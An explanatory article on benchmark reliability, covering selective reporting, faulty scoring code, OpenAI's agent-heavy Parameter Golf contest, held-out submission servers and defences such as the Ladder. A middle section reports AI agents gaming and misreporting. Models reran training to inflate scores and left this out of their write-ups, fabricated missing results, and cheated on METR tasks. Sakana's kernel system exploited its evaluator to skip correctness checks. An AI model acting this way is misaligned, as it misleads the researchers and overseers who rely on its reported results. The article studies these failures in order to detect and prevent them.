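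Whether a lead remains significant given hidden variants depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, so the method gives a range of answers for each lead. In one illustration, a lead remains significant with up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27. Under the correlations considered, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

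Yang and Chen then examined 394 pairs of neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available language models. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead wasn't statistically significant even assuming its developer had tested only one variant, so hidden selection can matter only for the other three. The third-place model's lead would stop being significant if its developer had tried as few as three variants.

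The correlation is hard to estimate. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. Across individual questions, the versions' answers had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard ranks models by an average that gives each benchmark equal weight, and the correlation between those averages was only 0.46. GSM8K has so few questions that it supplied about 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed much less on maths. In the 20-variant example, a correlation of 0.46 gives a 36% chance of a lucky pass, compared with 14% for 0.90.

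When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in MMLU as the random sample instead of single questions, the correlation between averages rose to 0.92. Anyone correcting a record for luck therefore has to decide first which source of luck to correct for, such as the choice of questions or the choice of subjects.

### What researchers are known to do

The dropped batch, its effect on SparseTSF's scores, and the xPatch developers' reason for keeping it are documented. The 5% and 64% are calculations that assume a group behaves in a certain way, and there is much less evidence about how groups actually behave.

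Nobody has shown that a forecasting group chose a large batch size to improve its score. Lin and colleagues say they chose theirs to make full use of the graphics card. But even with no intent to cheat, a group that compared several batch sizes by their test scores would probably have favoured large ones on ETTh1 and ETTh2 without knowing why.

Paper abstracts often mention the state of the art, so researchers have a motive to beat a record. Oh found that many of the leads behind such claims are fragile. On MMLU, the rate of fragile leads was highest among the top ten models and lower among the top 60. Using more than seven of the benchmark's 57 subjects barely changed the rate.

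Researchers also choose which datasets to report. Oh cites a 2025 study by Roque and colleagues, which found that selective reporting can make the vast majority of forecasting methods appear superior. Leaving out even one dataset can be enough. Without ETTh2, which Lin and colleagues did report, SparseTSF's corrected scores would place it in the top two in every remaining comparison.

The hardest damage to measure is sound work that goes unpublished. If a sound method scores 82% against a false record of 84%, its developers may not submit the paper, or reviewers may reject it. This is a reasonable guess given the incentives, but none of these studies counts such cases. For the same reason, nobody knows how often a group that falls short tries another 19 variants.

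If many groups test variants until one beats the record and then stop, newly published scores should cluster just above the old record. Such a cluster could be evidence of this practice but wouldn't prove it, because journals and conferences that favour new records would produce the same pattern by rejecting papers with lower scores. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the full list of runs behind each paper, including the failures. That list will matter more as AI agents take over the testing, because they can try far more variants than a person would and can copy an invalid method from one another.

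## What changes when AI agents produce and copy the scores?

In spring 2026, OpenAI ran an open contest called Parameter Golf, in which AI agents did much of the work. Participants trained a language model to predict a fixed collection of web text as well as possible. The model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight data-centre graphics cards. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries. The vast majority mentioned using coding agents, which write code, run it and react to the results.

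Participants posted entries publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI required each entry to include the model, the supporting code, the training log and a short write-up. Anyone could therefore take a leading entry, change one thing and submit the result.

### Why the probabilities have to add up to one

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities it gave to the T tokens that did come next, and the text is B bytes long, the contest's score is

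bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ p_T) / B

Lower scores are better. A token adds one bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and two bits if the model gave it 1/4. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable, since longer tokens are harder to predict but there are fewer of them.

A compression program could use the model's predictions to store the text in about as many bits per byte as the score, but only if the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. Suppose a text consists of the letters H and T, chosen by coin flips. In the long run, a model whose probabilities add up to one can't average less than one bit per letter. But a program that gives both H and T a probability of 0.9 always scores 0.15 bits per letter, even though its probabilities add up to 1.8 and it has predicted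 nothing. The score doesn't show this because the formula uses only the probability of the letter that came up.

### How a cache can break the score

Participants could lower their score by changing how they tested the model. The standard test cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no preceding text to predict from at the start of each block. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed all 2,037 of the contest's pull requests (how entries are submitted on GitHub). They found that overlapping the blocks lowered the score by 0.032 bits per byte without any change to the model. OpenAI accepted this kind of improvement. It also let entries keep training during the test, but only on text they had already been scored on.

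Some participants added an *n-gram cache*. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the cache counts the runs that have appeared so far in the test. If "the United" has come up ten times and "States" followed nine times, the cache gives "States" a probability of 0.9 the next time. The program then blends this with the neural network's own prediction:

P = λ × P_network + (1 − λ) × P_cache

Blending in n-gram counts is a legitimate technique that goes back to the 1980s. If the network's and the cache's probabilities each add up to one, the blended probabilities do too.

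The score is wrong if the cache's probabilities for the next token don't add up to 1. To save memory, a program might keep its counts in a table with too few slots, so that the counts of unrelated runs are added together. In a badly overfilled table, almost any run seems to have appeared about as often as its opening words, so the cache gives almost every possible next token a probability close to 1. The fault goes unnoticed because the program looks up only the probability of the token that did come next. If the cache has 90% of the weight in the blend, the loss is about 0.15 bits per token. At 2.4 bytes per token, the average for the contest's original vocabulary, the program would score about 0.06 without predicting anything.

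The best score that OpenAI verified before the deadline was 1.058, down from 1.2244 for the baseline it had supplied. (It later accepted a 1.057 from 1 May.)

On 27 March, nine days into the contest, the organisers banned n-gram caches and applied the ban to existing entries. In *Return to the Competition*, a participant's diary, Maio describes reaching 0.9642 with a cache and writing about it on the morning of the ban, but by that evening the score no longer counted.

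### Agents that copy the top entry

The organisers found that agents spread both good and bad ideas. Many entries were small changes to top-scoring ones, which often helped because other participants refined strong ideas quickly. But when an entry that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it.

OpenAI doesn't give a number for this. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's keyword search flagged 218 entries for n-gram caches, but it can't separate valid caches from invalid ones and may count entries whose code only mentions the technique.

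An agent told to lower the score can download the leading entry and test whether a change lowers the number further. If the fault is in the copied scoring code, the agent's own tests will also show the false improvement. In much the same way, forecasting researchers who built on Informer's code inherited its error of dropping a test batch.

Copying also makes it harder to learn from correct scores. Entries that used GPTQ, a way of compressing a network's weights, scored on average 0.155 bits per byte better than entries that didn't. But Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that among the 429 strongest entries (those below 1.10), GPTQ users did slightly worse. Nearly all strong entries had inherited GPTQ from earlier ones, so the first comparison mostly measured whether an entry came early or late in the contest.

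### How the organisers kept up

At times OpenAI received hundreds of entries a day, too many to inspect by hand. It built a triage bot on Codex, its coding agent, to monitor new entries and flag them for human review. For the main leaderboard, the organisers judged every entry, reproduced its result independently, and checked that it had been a record when it was submitted.

Rerunning an entry and reading its code catch different faults. An entry with an overfilled cache produces the same impossible score when it is rerun, so a person or a program has to read the code to find the fault. A rerun will probably reveal that a score came from a lucky run, which reading the code won't.

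To exclude lucky runs, the rules also required a new record to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, according to a guide to the contest on Mintlify, a site for software documentation. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Participants had to supply enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time.

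The guide converts the margin to about 0.0072 bits per byte, which is right only if the rule means nats per byte. If it means nats per token, the usual unit for a language model's loss, the margin is only about 0.002 bits per byte for a model whose tokens average 3.7 bytes, as they did in many later entries. OpenAI probably used nats per token, since the last improvement before the deadline took the verified record from 1.061 to 1.058, a gain of only 0.003, which is less than 0.0072.

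A 1% threshold protects less well when agents can easily try many variants, such as the 20 tried against a false record. The organisers therefore had good reason to repeat the runs themselves.

Entrants also had to prove that they had calculated their score correctly. Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?* warns that miscounting the bytes per token would lead to disqualification. A program that overstates B in the formula gets a lower score without making better predictions.

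### What happened to the other scores

OpenAI's checks covered only a small part of the public record. Paudel and Sheshappanavar looked for a score in each of the 1,810 entries left after they removed duplicates.

| Where the score came from | Entries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's verified leaderboard | 61 |
| Results file supplied by the participant | 1,268 |
| Participant's write-up or message | 135 |
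| Corrected by a language model | 14 |
| No score found | 332 |

About 4% of the 1,478 scores were verified. The rest are largely self-reported, and other people have already started using them. Maine, a participant, lists 456 entries on an unofficial results page, *Parameter Golf*, and calls those still open "likely valid". But an entry could also be open just because no organiser had reviewed it yet.

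Paudel and Sheshappanavar were more careful and left out 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected leaked test data. But this cut-off keeps scores such as Maio's 0.9642, which is still far better than anything OpenAI verified.

This matters for one of their main findings, that techniques lose their advantage among strong entries. They report that the clearest exception was *n-gram backoff*, which falls back on shorter runs when a long one hasn't appeared before. Among entries scoring below 1.10, the 20 or so that used it scored 0.080 better on average than the others. The others must average less than 1.10, so the backoff entries must average less than 1.02. That is better than the best score OpenAI ever verified, so the finding must rest mainly on scores that nobody reproduced. The gain may be real, since a correctly normalised blend can improve predictions, but faulty probabilities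 would produce the same pattern.

### Agents that report on their own experiments

In Parameter Golf, a person usually stood behind each entry. Researchers have also tested what agents report when they run a whole project alone.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test by Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-card time, without internet access, to invent a method of training language models that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

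On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's improvement, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, although its write-up claimed it did.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look better. In their working notes, both recognised that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them. The write-ups also presented the methods as new, although the notes show that the models had built on existing work.

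Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. They think the write-ups weren't directly untrue but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Readers would also mistake the best score from several attempts for the method's ordinary result, as with a NewLeaf paper that didn't mention its 20 training runs. The test covered only one research problem, so it can't show how often agents do this.

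Newer models did better on the same task, but their reports had a similar fault. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO, which was probably in Astra's training data. Astra didn't mention SDPO in its account of the method, even though it had searched the starting code for that name.

An earlier study, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), found that an AI agent invented experimental results. The researchers collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three large machine learning conferences. They tested the experimental stage on ten of these, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had four graphics cards and could write and run its own programs. It produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, typically after a program had failed to run and the agent made up the missing numbers.

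The writing in the finished papers gave little sign of the problem. Automated judges gave three models' write-ups of the ten projects average scores of 7.25 to 8.05 for clarity but only 5.05 to 6.05 for soundness. The 80% figure is not an estimate for current agents, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten tasks by hand and the model dates from early 2025.

Newer models still sometimes fabricate results. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

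Cheating can also leave an evaluator without a usable score. The independent evaluator METR tried to measure Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested before. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
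|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a table gave one of them without the rule used to calculate it, readers could not compare it with another model's time horizon.

### A hundredfold speedup

An agent can also produce a wrong score by finding a gap in the test. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing *kernels*, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics card. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) describes how language models wrote many versions of each kernel, and the system recorded them and combined the best. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard library for machine learning.

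Outsiders soon tested the kernels. One user found that Sakana's system made the work three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in the code.

Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported that this let the system avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The company apologised, tightened its tests and said it was revising its paper and results, according to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*.

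The developers of KernelBench, the benchmark that Sakana used, have since explained how exploits of this type work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one common pattern, a kernel that does nothing. If the test program has just calculated the right answer with PyTorch, that answer may still be in memory. The test then reads the same piece of memory and credits the answer to the kernel, which finished almost instantly.

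Sakana's researchers later measured how much such loopholes can inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups had been between 50 and 120 times. They also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions. The best results on it were about 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

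The original kernels are still in use as a baseline. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper from March 2026, compares its own agents with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels, because no other large public archive had suitable results. For each of 59 problems, it uses the fastest kernel that Sakana had recorded as correct, skipping any that a review found had gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. It copies Sakana's reported speedups for these kernels instead of running them, although those speedups were measured with older software and a different timing method. The review removes the false records it detects, but the comparison still has all the usual weaknesses of a copied baseline.

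### Which of these problems are new?

Human researchers have made nearly all of these mistakes without AI agents. They have reported the best of many runs, copied faulty code and published scores that nobody checked. The kernel that does nothing and the knowledge graph program that gives every answer the same score get perfect marks for similar reasons.

Agents can make many more attempts than people did, testing variants all night, and can find loopholes that a person would never have thought to look for. Sakana's system was searching for faster kernels, and it produced ones that skipped the work and avoided the correctness check, though Sakana hadn't told it to avoid the check.

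Errors can also spread and be corrected faster. In Parameter Golf, the verified score fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, and the invalid caches appeared and were banned within nine, while the dropped batch in forecasting code lasted for years. But Parameter Golf had paid organisers, public code and a single place to report problems. On a leaderboard that nobody maintains, agents could spread an invalid method just as quickly, and it might never be corrected.

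Agents also leave better evidence. Epoch AI could read the models' notes and see the reruns the write-ups left out. A developer who publishes an agent's full logs with its score gives readers the list of failed attempts that papers almost never include.

### Agents as checkers

The same tools, such as OpenAI's triage bot, also make scores easier to check, which could offset some of the damage. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used a language model for a simpler job, reviewing 389 scores that a program had extracted from participants' text. It confirmed 135, corrected 14 and rejected 240 as invalid. The review kept many stray numbers out of the analysis, but it couldn't show that the participants had measured their scores correctly.

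Lange and colleagues also had language models look for faults in the kernels. Preparing a kernel for testing on a graphics card takes at least a minute, while many copies of a language model can read kernels in parallel. The three checkers were right 82% of the time about whether a kernel would compile, 80% about memory errors and 73% about numerical errors. Guessing would have scored 50%, since half the kernels were faulty. These figures are rough because the developers tuned each checker on only 30 kernels, though the checkers also stayed accurate on about 20 new ones.

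At that accuracy, a checker is useful for sorting entries but not for verifying them. If 300 entries arrive in a day and 15 are invalid, a checker that is right 80% of the time on both kinds flags 12 of the invalid ones and 57 of the valid ones. Human reviewers then read 69 entries instead of 300, and three invalid ones go unflagged. Lange and colleagues used their checkers this way, to choose which kernels to test on real hardware.

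A checker may also be too lenient. In MLR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged experiments that Claude Code had run using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude gave significantly higher marks than Gemini. It might have favoured its own work or been a more generous judge in general, and ten tasks are too few to tell which. Either way, if the benchmark had used only one judge, the scores would have depended on which one.

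Rerunning published experiments would be more valuable than reading about them, and agents are getting better at parts of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* is sceptical about agents as independent researchers but accepts that they make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Repeating an experiment with published code and a known target score is closer to that kind of task than inventing a new method is.

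OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those involving launching one. An agent that reruns a baseline has to do both, and if it sets up the run badly, it produces another baseline score that is too low.

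## How much does a held-out submission server prevent?

Most Parameter Golf participants calculated their own scores, and OpenAI had to rerun the best entries to find out which scores were real. A *held-out submission server* avoids much of this work. The organisers keep the test answers secret, participants upload their method's outputs, and one official program scores them.

Keeping test sets secret matters more now that language models are trained on web text, which can include public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how much of several public test sets four language models reproduced when given a problem from the same set. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of the programming test HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. A high HumanEval score is weak evidence of programming ability in a model that has memorized most of the test.

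### From upload to ranking

Suppose LeafTest ran such a server. The organisers would publish the test photographs without the botanist's labels, and the NewLeaf group would upload its 1,000 answers. The server would score them with the same code it uses for every group and post the result, 83.0%. The rules would limit how often a group may upload, perhaps to twice a week.

Kaggle also divides each test set into a public and a private part, as Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Participants upload answers for all the items without being told which part each item belongs to. The leaderboard shows only the score on the public part during the contest, and the final ranking is based on the private part.

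Some servers take the program instead of its answers. Participants in *BatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope images of cells, submit a public code repository with training code and build instructions. The server then runs the program on private images, so participants see neither the images nor the correct answers.

### What the score proves

The posted 83.0% is the correct score for the uploaded answers, but it doesn't prove that NewLeaf produced them. The test photographs are public, so the group could have paid a second botanist to name the trees and uploaded those names.

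Uploading code rules this out, but the program's answers still don't show how the group trained it. *BatchBench* forbids any training on data from its four held-out sources, even indirectly through a pretrained model, although a program that broke this rule would still run normally.

Of the five ways to get a wrong number, a server deals well with some and hardly touches others:

| Cause of the wrong number | With a submission server |
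|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody can post a score without uploading answers that earn it |
| Faulty scoring code | Everyone gets the same program, including any fault in it |
| Different protocol | The server fixes the scoring rule but can't enforce the training rules |
| Copying error | Readers can compare the paper with the leaderboard |
| Badly run baseline | A weak run of an old method gets an accurate low score |

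A server that broke ties in favour of the right answer, for example, would have confirmed the inflated knowledge graph scores.

A server also protects only the scores submitted to it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the main image classification benchmark for years. Its yearly challenge had 100,000 test images with secret labels and 50,000 validation images for development. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, used the validation images as the test set for most of its experiments and sent only some results to the official server.

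### How scores give away the answers

Each score a server posts reveals a little about the secret answers. In *adaptive reuse*, people change their method in response to a score and test it again on the same items. After enough rounds, the method may partly fit those items, although nobody has seen the answers.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that doesn't require looking at the questions. Suppose a test asks whether each of 1,000 leaves is diseased. The attacker fills in 100 answer sheets by flipping a coin and uploads them all. Each sheet gets about 500 answers right, give or take 16. The attacker throws away those with fewer than 500. The 50 or so that remain have about 512 right on average, so each has about a 51.2% chance of being right on any one leaf. The attacker then takes the majority answer from these sheets for every leaf, which is right about 57% of the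 time.

Each sheet's advantage over chance is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. A vote among many sheets multiplies that advantage by roughly the square root of their number. With k submissions, the attack therefore inflates the score by an amount proportional to

√(k / n)

For answer sheets filled in by coin flips, the gain is about 0.22 × √(k/n) as long as k is well below n. An attacker who just picked the best of the k sheets would gain much less, because that gain grows only with √(log k / n).

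| Coin-flip sheets uploaded (1,000 yes-or-no items) | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

Rounding the posted scores to whole percentages wouldn't stop the attack, because the scores only need to be accurate to within 1/√n, or about 3 points here. A limit of two submissions a week would slow it down, since 100 sheets would take about a year, but someone with 30 accounts could upload them in under two weeks.

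Keeping part of the test set private exposes the attack. Blum and Hardt simulated it on 12,000 items, 4,000 of them public. The final answers scored far above chance on the public items and close to 50% on the other 8,000. But the private part can do this only once. A contest ends when the organisers reveal the private scores, but a benchmark server may keep scoring methods on the same items for years.

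### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell participants less. Their *Ladder* algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the best one so far by a set margin. Call the margin η, the error rate on display R, and the measured error rate of submission number t Eₜ. The rule is:

- If Eₜ < Rₜ₋₁ − η, display Eₜ, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, go on displaying Rₜ₋₁.

With a margin of 1 percentage point, five submissions might go like this:

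| Submission | Measured error | Has to be below | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 19.2% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 18% | 18% |

The participant learns only that submission 2 wasn't a full point better. In the coin-flip attack, the server would return the old number for most sheets, so the attacker couldn't tell which were slightly better than chance. With a one-point margin, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, even over many thousands of submissions.

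Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed error is very likely to stay within a constant times

(log k / n)^(1/3)

of the true error of the best submission so far. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies this bound by about 1.26, while it multiplies √(k/n) by 10. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(log k / n), so there may be some room for improvement.

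The Ladder doesn't show improvements smaller than its margin, even if they are real. Blum and Hardt also have a version that sets the margin automatically, from how much the losses of two submissions differ from item to item. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the order of the top ten hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody is cheating.

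If each participant has a separate Ladder, someone with many accounts gets more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version, which keeps one Ladder for each place in the ranking and doesn't depend on who submits.

### The reusable holdout

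The Ladder gives an accurate figure only for the best submission, but a researcher developing a method may need to know how well each version works. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a *reusable holdout* for this purpose, a program that controls the researcher's access to the secret data.

For each model, the program computes one score on the training data and another on the secret data. If they differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the secret-data score with some noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops returning scores. The researcher can test an enormous number of models this way, as long as few of them overfit the training data.

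Dwork and colleagues showed on pure noise that reusing an ordinary holdout can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and random labels, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can do better than 50% on random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the attributes.

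With the reusable holdout and a threshold of 4 points, the same procedure gave a valid estimate of the accuracy. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The proof requires stricter settings than these. An ordinary submission server would have to be changed to use this rule, because it receives only the test answers and the rule also needs the training score.

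### Baidu's 200 submissions

The ImageNet server allowed two submissions per week. According to a statement by ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48. In one five-day period in March, the team made more than 40 submissions.

*Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) presented the Baidu team's results on ImageNet, which counted an answer as wrong if the correct category wasn't among a method's five guesses. AIwire (2015) reported that the team's error rate fell from 5.98% to 4.58% on 11 May, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. MIT Technology Review covered the record in *Baidu's Artificial-Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) and later added a correction at the top of the article.

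The organisers noticed the irregularities on 14 May. They said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the challenge for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. It withdrew its paper, *Deep Image*, in July, and the withdrawal notice gives the reason as a mistake related to the server submissions. Baidu said it had found that a team leader directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed a member of the team, according to the South China Morning Post.

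The organisers objected that the team could pick the best of many similar versions and use the test results to decide what to work on next. They didn't dispute that the uploaded answers had earned the score.

We can estimate the first of these advantages. With 100,000 test images, an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 independent versions of equal quality would look about 0.18 points better than it was, which is most of the lead over Google. If the versions' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the figure would be only 0.06 points. But the versions were not equally good, and this calculation leaves out the second advantage, so nobody can say how much the extra submissions contributed to the 4.58% result.

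### How much overfitting happens in practice?

The coin-flip attack is a worst case. To find out what happens when ordinary participants reuse a test set, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the public and private parts of the test sets in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If participants had overfitted the public part, they would score lower on the private part.

Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting. In the four largest of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the biggest of which had 35,247 submissions, public and private scores differed by only about 1 point even among the top 10% of submissions, and not always in the direction that overfitting would produce. Five of the 34 contests had large average gaps between the two scores. One of these had public and private test data that weren't comparable, and the other four had very little test data,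 such as 90 public items or recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They don't rule out mild overfitting, because a more sensitive analysis found more small gaps than chance would produce.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original process for collecting and labelling ImageNet's validation images to build a new set of 10,000. They then tested old and new models on both the original set and the new one.

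| Accuracy on ImageNet | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 points |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Every model did much worse on the new images, but the ranking stayed almost the same. The newest models dropped the least, whereas years of overfitting to the original images should have made them drop the most. PNASNet, the best model on the original images, led the much older AlexNet by 26.4 points on those images and by 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of their candidate images.

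This method can't detect overfitting that affected all the models equally. It also doesn't guarantee the order of models with similar scores, since PNASNet fell from first to third. But the images it tested had public labels, and researchers had tuned on them without any server or submission limit, so in image classification, years of unrestricted reuse did little to distort the ranking.

Several things may explain why reuse does less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a score only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than the last in effect follow the Ladder's rule. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises research finding that a test with many categories also reveals less than one with yes-or-no questions.

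People who try to exploit the public score can succeed, at least until the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that one team in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other contests with wide gaps between public and final scores, though it chose them because their gaps were the widest.

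In theory, a server's scores can reveal enough about the test data to ruin a ranking, but in practice most people don't use them in a way that does. Submission limits and private portions of the test set therefore matter most when the test set is small or somebody is determined to win. Roelofs and colleagues even question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. But the contests they studied had all finished by 2019, and AI agents that automatically test thousands of small changes may behave more like the Higgs team than a typical participant.

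Some current tests also have far fewer than 10,000 items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

Public answers can still inflate language models' scores. Unlike the image classifiers, which learned from a fixed training set, a language model may have been trained on the test itself. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, cites GSM1k, a private imitation of a public arithmetic test, on which several model families scored up to 13 percent worse than on the original. Keeping the questions secret can prevent this inflation, but limiting submissions can't.

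### How the Netflix Prize improved a baseline

A contest can reward people for tuning a baseline, which a server alone can't make them do. The Netflix Prize offered a reward for predicting film ratings with at least 10% less error than Netflix's own system. Participants uploaded their predictions for secret ratings. The leaderboard showed the error on half of these ratings, the *quiz set*, and the other half decided the winner.

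Rendle and colleagues collected the quiz-set scores that different teams published for plain matrix factorization, the method that looked so weak on MovieLens 10M.

| Team or publication | RMSE on the quiz set (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Paterek | 0.9094 |
| Pragmatic Theory | 0.9088 |
| Big Chaos | 0.9028 |
| Pilaszy and colleagues | 0.9018 |
| BellKor | 0.8998 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.8985 |

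The 0.0109 gap between the first and last rows comes entirely from running the same basic method better. The best overall score in the contest improved by less, 0.0096, between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes, when teams were combining many models. A researcher who took 0.9094 as the baseline could have presented 0.8985 as a major advance.

The last two teams fitted the model with different procedures and got almost the same error, which suggests that both were near the lowest error the model can reach.

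The secret ratings only partly explain this improvement. The server put every team's result on the same scale, but teams also had a reason to improve simple methods. The winning entries combined dozens of models, so even a better version of a simple one was useful. The baseline would probably have stayed at 0.9094 if the server had listed only new methods or if teams had received no credit for improving old ones.

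### Servers in 2025 and 2026

Organisers are still launching new servers, and some have more protection than a single secret test set. *NitiBench+* has a secret test set, a public validation set, and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the test set if it leaks. For the 13 models tested so far, the test and validation scores differ by at most 0.16 points. If a new model scores much higher on the validation set than on the test set, the organisers will treat the gap as a sign that it was trained on the public questions.

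Some servers close, as happened with the Neural Latents Benchmark, which tests models of brain activity. It scored submissions through EvalAI, a platform that hosts such servers, but stopped accepting them after January 2026. It then released the evaluation data, warning that public access makes overfitting more likely. *GRAFT* (2026), which introduces a method tested on this benchmark, therefore explains in detail that its authors fixed their choices before using the test data. Readers of later papers will have to rely on such assurances, because the server can no longer count attempts.

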